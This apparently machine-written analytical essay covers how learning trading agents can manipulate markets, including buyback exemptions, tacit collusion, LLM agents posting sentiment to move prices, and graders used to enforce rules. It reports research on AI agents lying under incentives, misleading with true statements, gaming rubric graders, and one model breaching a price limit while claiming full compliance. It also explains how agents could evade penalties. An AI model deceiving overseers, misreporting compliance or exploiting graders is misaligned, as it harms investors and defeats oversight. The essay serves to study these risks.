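The rule appears stable. eCFR's *Purchases of equity securities by the issuer and affiliated purchasers* shows that the SEC's disclosure requirements still used the rule's definitions in June 2026. The SEC's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2026) lists no proposed change to the rule, though the printed version covers only rules that need an analysis of their effect on small businesses.

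The European Union's conditions for buybacks are similar. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1052* (European Commission, 2016), a company may not pay more than the higher of the price of the last independent trade and the highest independent bid, or buy more than 25% of average daily volume on the exchange it uses. If the share trades continuously, the company may not place orders during auctions. It must announce the programme's purpose and maximum size beforehand, and it generally may not sell its own shares while the programme runs. The exemption does not cover derivatives.

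Stabilisation is also exempt, even though its declared purpose is to support a price. After a company sells new shares, banks may buy some of them back if the price comes under pressure. For a first offering, they may do this for at most 30 days from the start of trading. They may never buy above the offering price, and someone must announce in advance that stabilisation may take place and aims to support the market price. Any test based on intent to move the price would flag these purchases. They are lawful partly because the public knows about them, and an agent's order data would not show whether anyone had made the announcement.

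Recent changes to the EU exemptions concern paperwork. Since December 2024, companies have had to publish only daily totals and average prices for their buybacks, according to Clifford Chance's *Listing Act changes to EU Market Abuse Regulation* (2024). In its *Report On the amendments to Commission Delegated Regulation 2016/1052 on buy-back programmes* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) proposed matching changes to the detailed rules but left the limits on price, time and volume unchanged.

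The EU also lets national regulators accept particular market practices. One is the liquidity contract, in which a company pays an investment firm to buy and sell its shares so that other investors can trade more easily. French and Spanish regulators, among others, have accepted such contracts. Article 13 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires each regulator to review the practices it accepts at least every two years, and acceptance in one country does not carry over to another. An agent's list of accepted practices would therefore need regular updates for each market. A trade that matches an accepted practice still needs a legitimate reason.

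### Manipulating within the conditions

Each of these provisions covers a standard activity by a known kind of trader, which allows it to be precise but also makes its protection narrow. Rule 10b-18 prevents a finding of manipulation based solely on the time, price or amount of a company's buybacks, or the number of brokers used. It would not protect a company that bought its shares while hiding good news. The EU's buyback exemption is broader in that it covers insider dealing as well as manipulation.

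A learning agent can also comply with every condition and still push up the price. Suppose it is running a buyback, and 3,000 shares are for sale at 50.02, 4,000 at 50.03 and 5,000 at 50.04. The agent is not allowed to be the first to pay 50.02. But once another trader buys 100 shares there, 50.02 becomes the last independent price, and the agent can buy the other 2,900. The next buyer has to pay 50.03, and then the agent can buy the remaining 3,900. If average daily volume is 100,000 shares, it can keep going until it has bought 25,000. If its reward includes contracts that gain when the share price rises, it has a reason to do this every day.

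Rule 10b-18 addresses part of this problem by generally excluding purchases between the announcement of a merger and its completion or the target shareholders' vote, when a company paying in shares may gain from a higher price. There are exceptions for some cash deals and for companies that keep to their previous buying pattern. The Code of Federal Regulations also denies protection to purchases that comply technically but are "part of a plan or scheme to evade the federal securities laws". Applying that exclusion requires judging the company's purpose, which the numerical conditions avoid.

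A designer who turns off all penalties for conduct on the list would therefore give the agent an incentive to manipulate through that conduct. It is safer to use the list to reduce particular penalties. For example, an agent running a buyback could be exempt from a penalty on ordinary price impact but still be checked for whether the firm's other positions gain from a higher price.

Banning everything outside the list would stop most lawful trading. Failing to meet Rule 10b-18 creates no presumption of manipulation, and the rule does not protect sales. If its conditions were applied to other agents, the hedger could not trade in the last ten minutes, when its contracts settle, and the investor buying 10,000 shares could not send a single order through three price levels.

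### How much trading the lists could cover

How much useful trading a list could cover depends on the agent's job. It could cover nearly all the trading of an agent that only runs buybacks, but Rule 10b-18 covers none of the trading of a market maker, a hedger or an ordinary investor. A liquidity contract might give a market maker some protection, but only when it trades the shares of companies that hire it, and only where the regulator has accepted the practice.

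The volume limit also caps the share of all trading that the rule can protect. On a day of average volume, leaving aside block purchases and trading halts, a company may buy at most a quarter of the shares traded. The rule does not protect sellers, so even if every company bought the maximum, it would cover no more than an eighth of all buying and selling. Actual coverage must be far lower, because most companies do not buy that much every day. In Europe, the buyback exemption does not allow orders in closing auctions for continuously traded shares, and trading has shifted from continuous markets towards those auctions and other mechanisms, according to Finance Magnates' *ESMA Reviews EU Equity Trading Shifts as Liquidity Remains Stable*.

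The EU rules let a company keep buying its own shares during periods when it would otherwise have to stop, such as just before it publishes its results, if it fixes the dates and amounts in advance or lets an independent investment firm decide when to buy. Both conditions take away discretion that the company could abuse, and this approach might be useful more widely.

A designer could apply this idea to a hedging agent. A fixed formula would set how many shares to buy and over what period, and purchases within that plan would be exempt from the penalty on price impact. The agent could still choose when to place each order, so the period should be long enough to keep it from concentrating its purchases in the final minutes. A fixed plan can be expensive if other traders discover it and buy first. It would also be of little use to a market maker, whose quotes have to respond to other people's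 orders.

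## Collusion without agreement between trading agents

A firm could apply every penalty and constraint discussed so far and still have an agent that helps distort prices, because some distortions result from the combined behavior of several firms' agents. Of these, economists have mostly studied tacit collusion, in which rivals hold back from competing without communicating, because each has learned that holding back is profitable as long as the others do the same.

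Suppose two agents at different firms, A and B, know that a share is worth 12 cents more than its price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price. The table gives each agent's profit in dollars, with A's first.

| | B buys 3,000 | B buys 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A buys 3,000 | 180, 180 | 150, 200 |
| A buys 4,000 | 200, 150 | 160, 160 |

Each agent earns more in a given session by buying 4,000, whatever the other does. Competing agents therefore end up with 160 dollars each, although each would earn more if both bought 3,000. They can sustain the smaller purchases if they trade repeatedly. Suppose A buys 3,000 until B buys more, and 4,000 in every session after that. By buying 4,000, B gains 20 dollars once and loses 20 in every later session. B therefore has no reason to switch if it values the next session's profit at least half as much as this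 session's.

Investors who sell to the agents receive two cents a share less than they would under competition, and the price ends up six cents below the share's value instead of four.

### Speculators that learned to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning agents would reach this outcome by themselves. They modelled a market where informed speculators could collude, then replaced the speculators with Q-learning agents. The market generalises a standard model by Albert Kyle, according to the discussion slides of Yang (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In Kyle's model, informed traders and "noise" traders, who trade for unrelated reasons, send orders that execute immediately, and the price depends on the total. Here the agents trade repeatedly. Agent $i$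 looks for the order $x_i$ that solves

$$V_i(s) = \max_{x_i}\bigl\{\mathbb{E}[u_i \mid s, x_i] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}[V_i(s') \mid s, x_i]\bigr\},$$

where $s$ is the current situation, $s'$ the next one, $u_i$ the immediate profit and $\rho$ the weight on the future. The equation contains no term for the other agents' profits.

Economists often measure collusion by placing the average profit $\bar\pi$ on a scale from the competitive profit $\pi_N$ to the fully collusive profit $\pi_M$:

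$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}.$$

In the table above, 160 dollars scores 0 and 180 dollars scores 1. Dou and colleagues found that their agents sustained profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent". They identify two mechanisms. Goldstein (2026) explains in slides for a European Central Bank forum that the amount of noise trading determines which one operates.

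When there is little noise, the agents use price triggers. If B buys an extra 1,000 shares, the price rises by seven cents instead of six. A cannot see B's order, but if noise traders usually move the price by only a tenth of a cent, A can infer the extra buying from the price and respond by trading aggressively for a while. This mechanism also requires enough investors who do not react to information.

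When noise traders move the price by five cents, an agent can learn nothing from one extra cent. The agents still keep their orders small, this time because of a learning bias that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose both agents buy 4,000 shares just as noise traders push the price up by five cents. Each loses 40 dollars. Had both bought 3,000, each would have made 30 dollars. An agent that lowers its estimate of the larger order's value after such bad luck will rarely try that order again, so it does not find out that the estimate is too low. It does correct estimates that are too high, because it keeps using the orders that look good. Larger orders have more variable results, so the agent wrongly abandons them more often. Because all the agents learn this way, they all become cautious.

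Goldstein labels the price triggers "artificial intelligence" and the bias "artificial stupidity". Both mechanisms reduced liquidity and made prices less informative. Goldstein argues that such experiments transfer to real markets better than laboratory studies of people do, because both the experiments and the markets involve algorithms. That is a fair point about the method, but real trading agents may learn in other ways, and the over-pruning result depends on how the agent learns.

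### Where this may be lawful

Collusion generally breaks competition law only if the firms have had some contact. The US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and EU law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Two firms whose agents separately learned to buy 3,000 shares have therefore probably not broken competition law. That would change if their traders had discussed the pattern, shared their planned orders, or agreed to use the same agent to reduce competition.

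Market abuse law probably does not apply either. Both agents placed genuine orders and kept the shares, and no rule requires traders to buy as much as their information justifies. Even under the broader European definition, an authority would have to argue that the price was artificial because two traders had bought too little.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. The objection is sound as a point about legal guilt, but it does not affect the finding that prices were less informative, the outcome a designer would want to prevent.

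Regulators have begun to treat the problem as a risk to financial stability. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, considered how AI models could threaten the financial system, including through collusion that arises from an unconstrained goal of maximising profit (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE speech monsters in the deep*, 2024). In November 2026, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

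### Bubbles that agents create together

Agents that plan ahead can create bubbles as well as hold back. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, covered in October by Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), adds arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing only up to a limit, and trend followers. A few informed speculators create a bubble by buying aggressively together, then sell together at a profit. They can also do the reverse and drive the price too low. According to Goldstein, the learning agents coordinated on such price paths, causing crash-like reversals and higher volatility.

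An example shows why this is hard to attribute to any one agent. Suppose a share is worth 100 dollars and three agents buy 500 shares each. Each purchase raises the price by 50 cents. Trend followers start buying once the price has risen by 80 cents, and push it up another two dollars. The price peaks at 103.50. The agents have paid 100.75 on average and sell at an average of 102.75, so each makes 1,000 dollars. An agent trading alone would attract no followers and make nothing.

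Without one of the agents, the other two still raise the price by a dollar, the trend followers still join in, and the price peaks at 103.00. Each agent's distortion, measured against the price without that agent, is therefore only 50 cents, and the three distortions add up to 1.50 dollars of a 3.50-dollar bubble.

Splitting the agent's profit by source fails completely. At the prices the market would have had without it, the agent would have bought at 100.50 on average and sold at 102.50, making the same 1,000 dollars. By this measure, all of its profit came from following a trend and none from moving the price.

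These trades are more likely than restraint to fall under market abuse law, because buying to draw in other buyers can be manipulation even when a trader acts alone. But an authority that brought a case against one firm would face the same attribution problem.

### When both sides gain from a higher price

*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler reason for agents to inflate a price: they all own the asset. The model has two agents, a market maker and a "taker", who represent the two sides of a whole market. In each round, the market maker sets how strongly trades will move the price, and the taker chooses how much to trade. Neither can borrow or sell short. Each agent's reward is the change in the total value of its cash and shares, with shares valued at the market price.

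The model sets the trade price so that neither side expects to profit from the trade itself. An agent's expected reward is then the expected price change multiplied by the number of shares it holds. If the maker holds 60 shares and the taker 40, a one-dollar rise earns the maker 60 dollars and the taker 40.

Foscari and colleagues compare the market price with what it would have been under the same news but without any price impact. If a purchase raises the price by a fraction $a$, a sale lowers it by a fraction $b$, and the taker buys with probability $\varphi$, the average change per round in the logarithm of the ratio between the two prices is

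$$\mu = \varphi\log(1+a) + (1-\varphi)\log(1-b).$$

One of their simulations uses $a=b=0.25$ and $\varphi=0.7$, which makes $\mu$ about 0.07, so the market price typically doubles relative to the impact-free price in ten rounds. With $\varphi=0.3$, $\mu$ is about −0.13 and the price collapses. They ran each case 50 times for 1,000 trading days.

The agents in those runs followed fixed strategies. In separate experiments with $\varphi$ at one half, agents that adjusted their strategies in small, noisy steps towards higher reward moved into the overpricing region from all the starting points shown. Purchases still raised the price, but sales no longer lowered it. The paper also proves that such learners reach the region in finite time under certain conditions.

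Foscari and colleagues call the result a "proof-of-concept instability" and do not predict that real prices will rise without limit. The model includes no one who could bet against an inflated price, and the taker learns how much to trade but not whether to buy or sell. The shared incentive also disappears in markets such as prediction markets, where every holding is matched by an equal and opposite one.

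Changing the reward can partly fix this problem, but not the bubble. If the designer values the shares at the impact-free price, the two agents' gains from trading always add up to zero, and a taker that pays an inflated price loses money. Outside a simulator, the designer can again only estimate that price.

### How an ordinary penalty can make collusion easier

A designer who knows only one agent's orders cannot tell from them whether it is colluding. Buying 3,000 shares is exactly what each of two competing agents would do if the price were nine cents too low, but it is less than they would buy if the price were 12 cents too low. To tell these cases apart, the designer would need to know what the agents knew and how they would have responded to each other.

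Penalties meant for other kinds of manipulation can also produce the collusive outcome. Suppose both firms charge their agents 25 dollars for every cent by which they move the price. Buying 3,000 shares then costs an agent 75 dollars in penalties, and buying 4,000 costs 100. If B buys 3,000, A's reward after the penalty is 105 for buying 3,000 and 100 for buying 4,000. If B buys 4,000, A's reward is 75 for buying 3,000 and 60 for buying 4,000. The smaller order is better in both cases, so the agents no longer need repeated sessions or threats to sustain the collusive outcome. The penalties reduce price impact as intended, but they also make the price less accurate.

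### Terms aimed at collusion

A designer could instead charge the agent for profit above the competitive level,

$$r' = r - \lambda\max(0,\; r - \pi_N).$$

With $\pi_N$ at 160 dollars, A's reward becomes:

| $\lambda$ | Both buy 3,000 | Only A buys 4,000 | Both buy 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 200 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 170 | 180 | 160 |
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 140 | 120 | 160 |

At 0.5, the charge halves both the gain from abandoning restraint and the later loss, so restraint is profitable under the same condition as before. At 1, A gains nothing from either colluding or ending the collusion. At 2, both agents do best if they both compete, but an agent that has already settled on 3,000 loses by switching alone.

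The designer also has to know $\pi_N$, which depends on how far the price was from the share's value. If the gap were 12.7 cents instead of 12, competing agents would earn about 180 dollars each, the same as the colluding pair. An agent with unusually good forecasts would constantly incur the penalty.

An audit could look for profitable deviations that the agent ignores. The auditor holds the other agents' orders fixed and calculates

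$$G = \max_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}[r(x', x_B)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x_A, x_B)].$$

In the table, $G$ is 20 dollars when both agents buy 3,000. The measure is well suited to detecting over-pruning, where the agent passes up money by mistake. For price triggers, the auditor must count only the current session, because over many sessions the agent does better by avoiding retaliation. A positive $G$ does not prove collusion, because an honest informed trader may also give up profit today. In the market that Dou and colleagues model, for example, investors trade cautiously to avoid giving away their information. Harm is also possible when $G$ is zero, since the agents in *The Invisible Handshake* inflate the price by pursuing their immediate reward. The audit should also use profit before penalties, because the two agents with the impact charge would otherwise pass.

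A third possibility is to vary the training. The designer can make the agent retry order sizes it has abandoned, which directly counters over-pruning, and train it against rivals that learn by different methods. Varied training helps less with price triggers, because the agent may learn to compete with aggressive rivals and hold back with cautious ones. A stricter version would fix the agent's order at the competitive size whatever its rivals do. In the two-agent example this would end the collusion, since B's best response to 4,000 is also 4,000. But A's firm would earn 20 dollars less per session than it does by colluding, and it has no commercial reason to give up that money to avoid conduct that is probably lawful.

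A regulator could test several firms' agents together. A paper published by the Kansas City Fed recommends that stress tests include a scenario that accounts for the structure of the AI market. In a simulator, the regulator would know the share's true value and could calculate $\Delta$ directly. Firms would have to hand over working copies of their agents, and the regulator would have to repeat the test whenever a firm retrained one.

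## Language-model agents: manipulative statements and rules given in words

The agents described so far can move prices only through their orders. A language-model agent can also move them by persuading people to trade, as in a pump and dump, without sending any suspicious orders. But its designer can also give it rules in plain English, and so may not need a formula for manipulation.

### The law on misleading statements

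In the United States, the SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule also prohibits leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the rest of the statement misleading. The speaker must have intended to deceive or, in most courts, been reckless.

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation makes people liable for spreading false information if they knew or ought to have known it was false. It also covers some sincere opinions. Someone who takes a position in an asset, comments on it in the media and profits from the effect on its price must disclose the conflict of interest.

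Penalties on orders do not measure any of these elements. Suppose an agent buys 10,000 shares gradually over a morning, posts an invented takeover rumour and sells as the price rises. It cancels no large orders and never trades with itself, so penalties for those actions would not apply. An estimate of price distortion would include the rumour's effect if the simulated traders read posts, but it would not show whether the rumour was false.

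### A trader that controls the tone of posts

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd tested whether a learning trader would use posts to its advantage. A simulated exchange replayed all Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund from five days. About every 30 seconds, the trader's neural network produced two numbers. The first determined how many shares to buy or sell, with holdings limited to 1,000 shares long or short. The second, between −1 and 1, determined the tone of a post.

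A program turned the tone into words such as "extremely negative" and passed them, with a list of recent orders, to Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta. The model wrote a post in the style of an opinionated stock analyst. The trader's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value, and it was not told what either number did.

A sentiment trader read a sample of recent posts about once a minute. Llama had written most of them beforehand, based on the real orders. Another model labelled each post negative, neutral or positive, and the sentiment trader bought or sold according to the label with the most support. It followed a fixed strategy, unlike the learning trader. The table gives the average profit per one-hour session, in dollars, calculated from Byrd's results for the nine securities.

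| Set-up | Learning trader | Sentiment trader |
|---|---|---|
| Each trader alone | 518 | 11 |
| Both together, no posts by the learning trader | 533 | −17 |
| Both together, with posts by the learning trader | 803 | −20 |

The learning trader's average profit was 50% higher with posts, and it rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the trader learned to influence prices through its posts.

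The evidence is weaker than the 50% figure makes it seem. Byrd ran 180 sessions in each of the two joint set-ups and reports no significance test. If the sessions were independent, the 270-dollar difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors, though comparing the same days with and without posts might give a clearer answer. Even when the learning trader posted nothing, adding the sentiment trader to the market changed the learning trader's average profit a lot, raising it from 164 to 826 dollars on Tesla and lowering it from 837 to 437 on AMD.

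The sentiment trader lost about 2.50 dollars more per session when the learning trader posted, less than 1% of the learning trader's extra profit. If the posts caused that profit, nearly all of it came from the replayed orders, which could not react to the posts or to the price changes that followed. Byrd also tested the learning trader on the same hour of data it had trained on. When it traded alone in a later half-hour, its average profit was only 20 dollars. A sentiment trader that could learn might also have stopped relying on the feed.

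The experiment also shows that one program can have the motive for a false statement while another writes it. One post described 10,000 shares being sold within minutes, which had not happened. The trading network had a stake in the price but chose only the post's tone, and Llama, which had no stake, invented the sale. It would be hard to show that either program knew the statement was false and meant to profit from it.

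### Other tests of persuasion and deception

Byrd's trader was rewarded only for profit, but training can also reward persuasion directly. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models on the sales pitches, campaign messages and news posts that a simulated audience preferred. They measured the rates of five kinds of harmful content in each model's output, and nine of the ten rates rose even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. For example, the rate of disinformation in one model's news posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%. The exception was the rate of disinformation in the other model's news posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the same training method.

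Some models deceive without such training. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro often lied when it had an incentive but no instruction to do so. Gemini 2.5 Flash lied much less then, although it readily deceived when instructed to. Further training on honest responses reduced lying in the few models tested.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) argues that if many trading agents use similar language models and read the same feed, one invented post could make them all trade in the same direction. Their orders would be genuine, so the volume would be harder to flag than wash trading. The paper's tests cover a single portfolio and leave out price impact, so they do not test this claim. Evidence on whether such agents herd is mixed. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), optimistic beliefs spread and produced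 bubbles in a simulation of up to 1,000 agents, but in Federal Reserve experiments language models herded less than people did.

### Penalties and bans for statements

The most direct penalty would be one for false statements. A program could split each post into claims, compare them with company filings and market data, and subtract an amount from the agent's reward for each false one. This would catch the invented sale of 10,000 shares. It could not judge whether a prediction that a share will soar is true, and it would miss statements that are true but misleading.

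In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study true but misleading statements, which they call paltering. In one example, a model tells a customer that a fund has historically shown strong returns but leaves out its high risks. They also examined two small Llama models trained as shopping assistants on customers' approval. When it had no information about a feature, one model claimed that the product had it 85% of the time after this training, up from 21% before. Paltering also became more common, and its estimated harm to customers' choices nearly doubled, to more than that of unverified claims. The training included no truthfulness check, so the experiment does not show that a check would push a model from lies to half-truths. But an agent that is penalized only for false claims has an obvious reason to choose true ones that mislead.

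Liang and colleagues also offer a way to measure something close to the mental element of the offence. They ask the model how likely it thinks a statement is to be true, $p$, and record whether it asserts the statement, $y$. Across many statements, they calculate

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. The index is near 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs, or consistently reverse them, as a liar's would. It is near 1 if the model makes claims regardless of whether it believes them, which resembles recklessness. Training on approval raised the index by about 0.29. The index describes a batch of statements, however, so it cannot establish what the model believed when it wrote a particular post.

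A designer could instead ban the agent from posting while it holds a position. This would stop it from promoting shares it already owns, but not from posting before it trades. The agent that has to buy 10,000 shares starts with none, so it could still post a negative rumour. If other traders then lowered their quotes by two cents, it would save 200 dollars, as much as it saved with the decoy order. The ban would have to block trading for some time after each post and cover the firm's linked positions. It would also stop market makers, which nearly always hold a position, from posting, along with investors who publish honest research on shares they own. Requiring the agent to disclose its position, as EU law does, is less restrictive, although disclosure does not excuse a false claim.

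Separating the writing program from the trading program can also help, but Byrd's design already did this in part. The trading network wrote nothing and the language model did not know what the trader held, yet the tone setting still connected the trader's reward to the posts. A firm would have to remove that connection and reward the writing program for something other than trading profit. It would also have to hide posts from the trading program until publication, so that the program could not buy ahead of them. Managers would reintroduce the incentive to manipulate if they then chose between versions of the writing program by the firm's total profit.

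An agent that only executes orders does not need to post messages, so software can fully enforce a ban on posting by removing that ability. This does not work for agents that talk to clients, such as the bots that banks use for currency quotes, because they need to send messages.

### Giving the agent the law in words

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes settings should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit the people they work for. Earlier legal scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, and that future agents could consult lawyers in hard cases. A designer could then give a trading agent the text of Article 12 instead of inventing a penalty for cancelled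 orders.

Instructions change behavior, but unevenly. Nandi and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder about conduct to their market-making tests. Without other controls, Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions without the reminder and 2 of 30 with it. Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely traded with itself anyway, and the reminder cut its completed two-sided trading by about a fifth with no detectable benefit. The researchers also asked Sonnet to design orders that would evade their surveillance rules, and it refused in all 240 rounds. Sonnet recognized manipulation when the request described it, but still broke a trading rule by accident while doing lawful work.

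*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model traders written rules such as daily price limits, which are much simpler to apply than a ban on misleading signals. GPT-6 Astra broke a rule with 8% of its submitted orders, and Claude Fable and Kimi K3 with about 12%, though the instructions left out some of the information needed to comply. In an earlier test, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a price had risen 15.4%, beyond the 10% limit, then placed the order anyway and wrote that it complied with every rule.

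### Turning a grader's verdict into a reward

Written instructions leave the reward unchanged, so an agent that keeps training on profit can learn to ignore them. A designer can bring the legal standard into the reward by having a second language model grade each session. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common method. The designer writes a list of criteria and gives each a weight $w_k$, positive for good conduct and negative for bad. The grader sets $g_k$ to 1 if criterion $k$ is met and 0 otherwise, and the reward is

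$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Suppose the criteria are that the agent completed its purchase (weight 2), that it explained its orders (weight 1) and that it gave a misleading impression of supply or demand (weight −3). If the agent explains its orders every time, its rewards are:

| Session | Reward |
|---|---|
| Honest, purchase completed | 1.00 |
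| Honest, purchase not completed | 0.67 |
| Decoy, purchase completed, grader notices | 0.50 |
| Decoy, purchase completed, grader misses it | 1.00 |

On a day when the agent can complete the purchase only by using a decoy, it earns more on average by using one if the grader misses more than a third of decoys.

Without the grader, a compliance officer would have to review every session. Unlike a recogniser trained on order sequences, the grader can read posts, look for missing facts and flag a tactic as manipulative even if nobody has listed it.

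### How graders fail

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a grader's score into three parts,

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the score the conduct deserves, $B$ is the grader's bias and $\epsilon$ is random error. Random errors largely cancel out over many sessions, but bias doesn't. If a grader tends to believe confident explanations, the agent can raise its reward by explaining itself more confidently.

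Mahmoud and colleagues measured this on medical and science questions. They trained a small language model with either a weak or a strong grader, then had three leading models check the criteria it had newly learned to satisfy. With the weak grader, the share of these criteria rejected by all three models rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The most common specific error was accepting an answer that met only part of a multi-part criterion. Legal tests often have several parts, so a grader might accept that an order had a legitimate reason without checking whether the agent placed it in good faith.

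A better grader did not fix gaps in the criteria. In the medical test with the strong grader, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers 86% of the time, but the same judges without the criteria preferred the original model's answers 78% of the time. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain. The trained model improved on those criteria and got slightly worse on the ones describing what to avoid. Market abuse law consists mostly of things to avoid. A designer can give prohibitions more weight, but would still have to describe the many ways to mislead someone.

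Researchers have proposed partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each training step, which makes the reward harder to exploit. Removing 30% to 50% of them worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weaknesses in the criteria before training starts.

Graders also make mistakes about trading when no agent is being trained against them. Luo and colleagues gave four language models short trading records and asked whether a marked trade or order belonged to a manipulative pattern. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found. The models scored between 61% and 71%, compared with 89% for a simple statistical classifier trained on 900 labelled examples. Pump and dump was the hardest pattern for three of the models, which scored between 37% and 46% on it. The records contained only trades and orders,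 so a grader that could read the posts might do better.

The models' answers also depended on details that should not have mattered. Replacing account names that hinted at a trader's role with neutral ones lowered F1 by 8 to 18 percentage points. One rewording of the instructions lowered Claude Fable's score by 8 points, and another raised it by 2.

In a separate test, Claude Fable reviewed 128 orders that the simulator had rejected. It wrongly accepted 8 when it saw only the order, the rules and the trader's situation, and 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation. Telling it to check the explanation reduced the wrong acceptances to 2. The other three models showed no clear effect. An agent trained with a grader like this could learn to write more persuasive explanations instead of trading more lawfully. The designer could hide the explanations from the grader, but a hedger's reasons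 may be what makes its trade lawful. A dated hedge calculation from a separate program would be safer evidence than the trader's own explanation.

### Law-following AI and the specification problem

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, list four advantages of law over moral principles as a constraint on AI: democratic legislatures enact it, it comes from recognised texts, it is usually more precise, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. The first two hold for market manipulation, but the other two are weaker. American courts disagree about when genuine trades are manipulative, and the tribunal hearing Jane Street's appeal has not yet ruled on trades from January 2024. A grader told to apply the law would still have to choose between competing readings of it.

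Workshop participants raised related problems. A law-following agent might read a statute literally or according to its purpose, and automatic compliance could make rules far stricter in practice than legislators intended. For example, a market maker that followed the broad European wording literally might stop displaying large orders.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for people may not suit large numbers of capable agents, which could learn to get around rules against manipulation. Even perfect obedience to the law would allow some harm. For example, two agents that each learned to buy 3,000 shares instead of 4,000 are probably acting lawfully.

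The workshop report suggests that an agent could judge whether an action is legal by predicting how a court would rule. For a trading agent, this could mean allowing an order or post only if the predicted probability of a manipulation finding is below some limit. The designer would have to choose the limit, which court's rulings to predict, and what evidence to give the model. The model would still have no record of what other traders believed or what the price would have been without the agent.

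Written standards therefore mostly move the specification problem to the grader. Developers no longer have to list every forbidden pattern, which is especially useful for statements, since no simple formula captures whether a post is misleading. But the grader makes mistakes, and training rewards the agent for exploiting them. Better models should make fewer mistakes. Firms can also reduce the agent's incentive to exploit them by using the grader to review posts before publication, without training the agent on its verdicts.

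## Checking whether the agent has moved to another form of manipulation

Suppose a designer penalises decoy orders, retrains the agent and finds that the decoys have stopped. The agent may now be trading honestly, or it may be manipulating the price in a way the penalty does not measure. The number of decoys is the same in both cases, so the designer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

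AI safety researchers call this kind of replacement the nearest unblocked strategy, a name from Eliezer Yudkowsky's undated Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*. In its main example, programmers build an AI to make people happy, and it starts planning to give them heroin. The programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it looks for a new drug that isn't on the list. Later it plans to pay people to administer the heroin. Each plan makes roughly the smallest change that avoids the latest penalty.

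When a penalty makes an agent's best strategy less rewarding than the alternatives, the agent switches to the next most profitable one. The replacement is often similar, because whatever made the original profitable still works. For example, an agent penalised for each cancellation message can use a decoy order that expires automatically. The replacement can also look very different. The round trips that Tsaknaki and colleagues studied profit from price impact alone and need no cancelled orders.

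According to Arbital, a system is likely to get around a ban when it searches for whatever achieves its goal, has too many options for anyone to list, and has designers who cannot define exactly what they want. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square has no loophole because anyone can check all nine squares. A ban on trades between a firm's own accounts is almost as exact, but it does not cover prearranged trades with an associate.

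Profit minus penalties is a common reward for trading agents, though a commenter on the article doubted that anyone would build a system that maximises one thing and excludes bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, "because that looks totally doomed". The article recommends allowing only a list of known good strategies instead of banning bad ones. In trading, the legal safe harbours are the nearest thing to such a list, but they cover very little of what a market maker or hedger does.

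### When a stand-in reward can be exploited

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to train on a stand-in for the reward the designer really wants. They call the pair of rewards hackable if there are two strategies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{stand-in}}(\pi) > J_{\text{stand-in}}(\pi').$$

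$J$ is a strategy's expected total reward. For a trading agent, the true reward might be profit minus the harm from all manipulation, and the stand-in reward would be profit minus a penalty on the manipulation the designer can measure.

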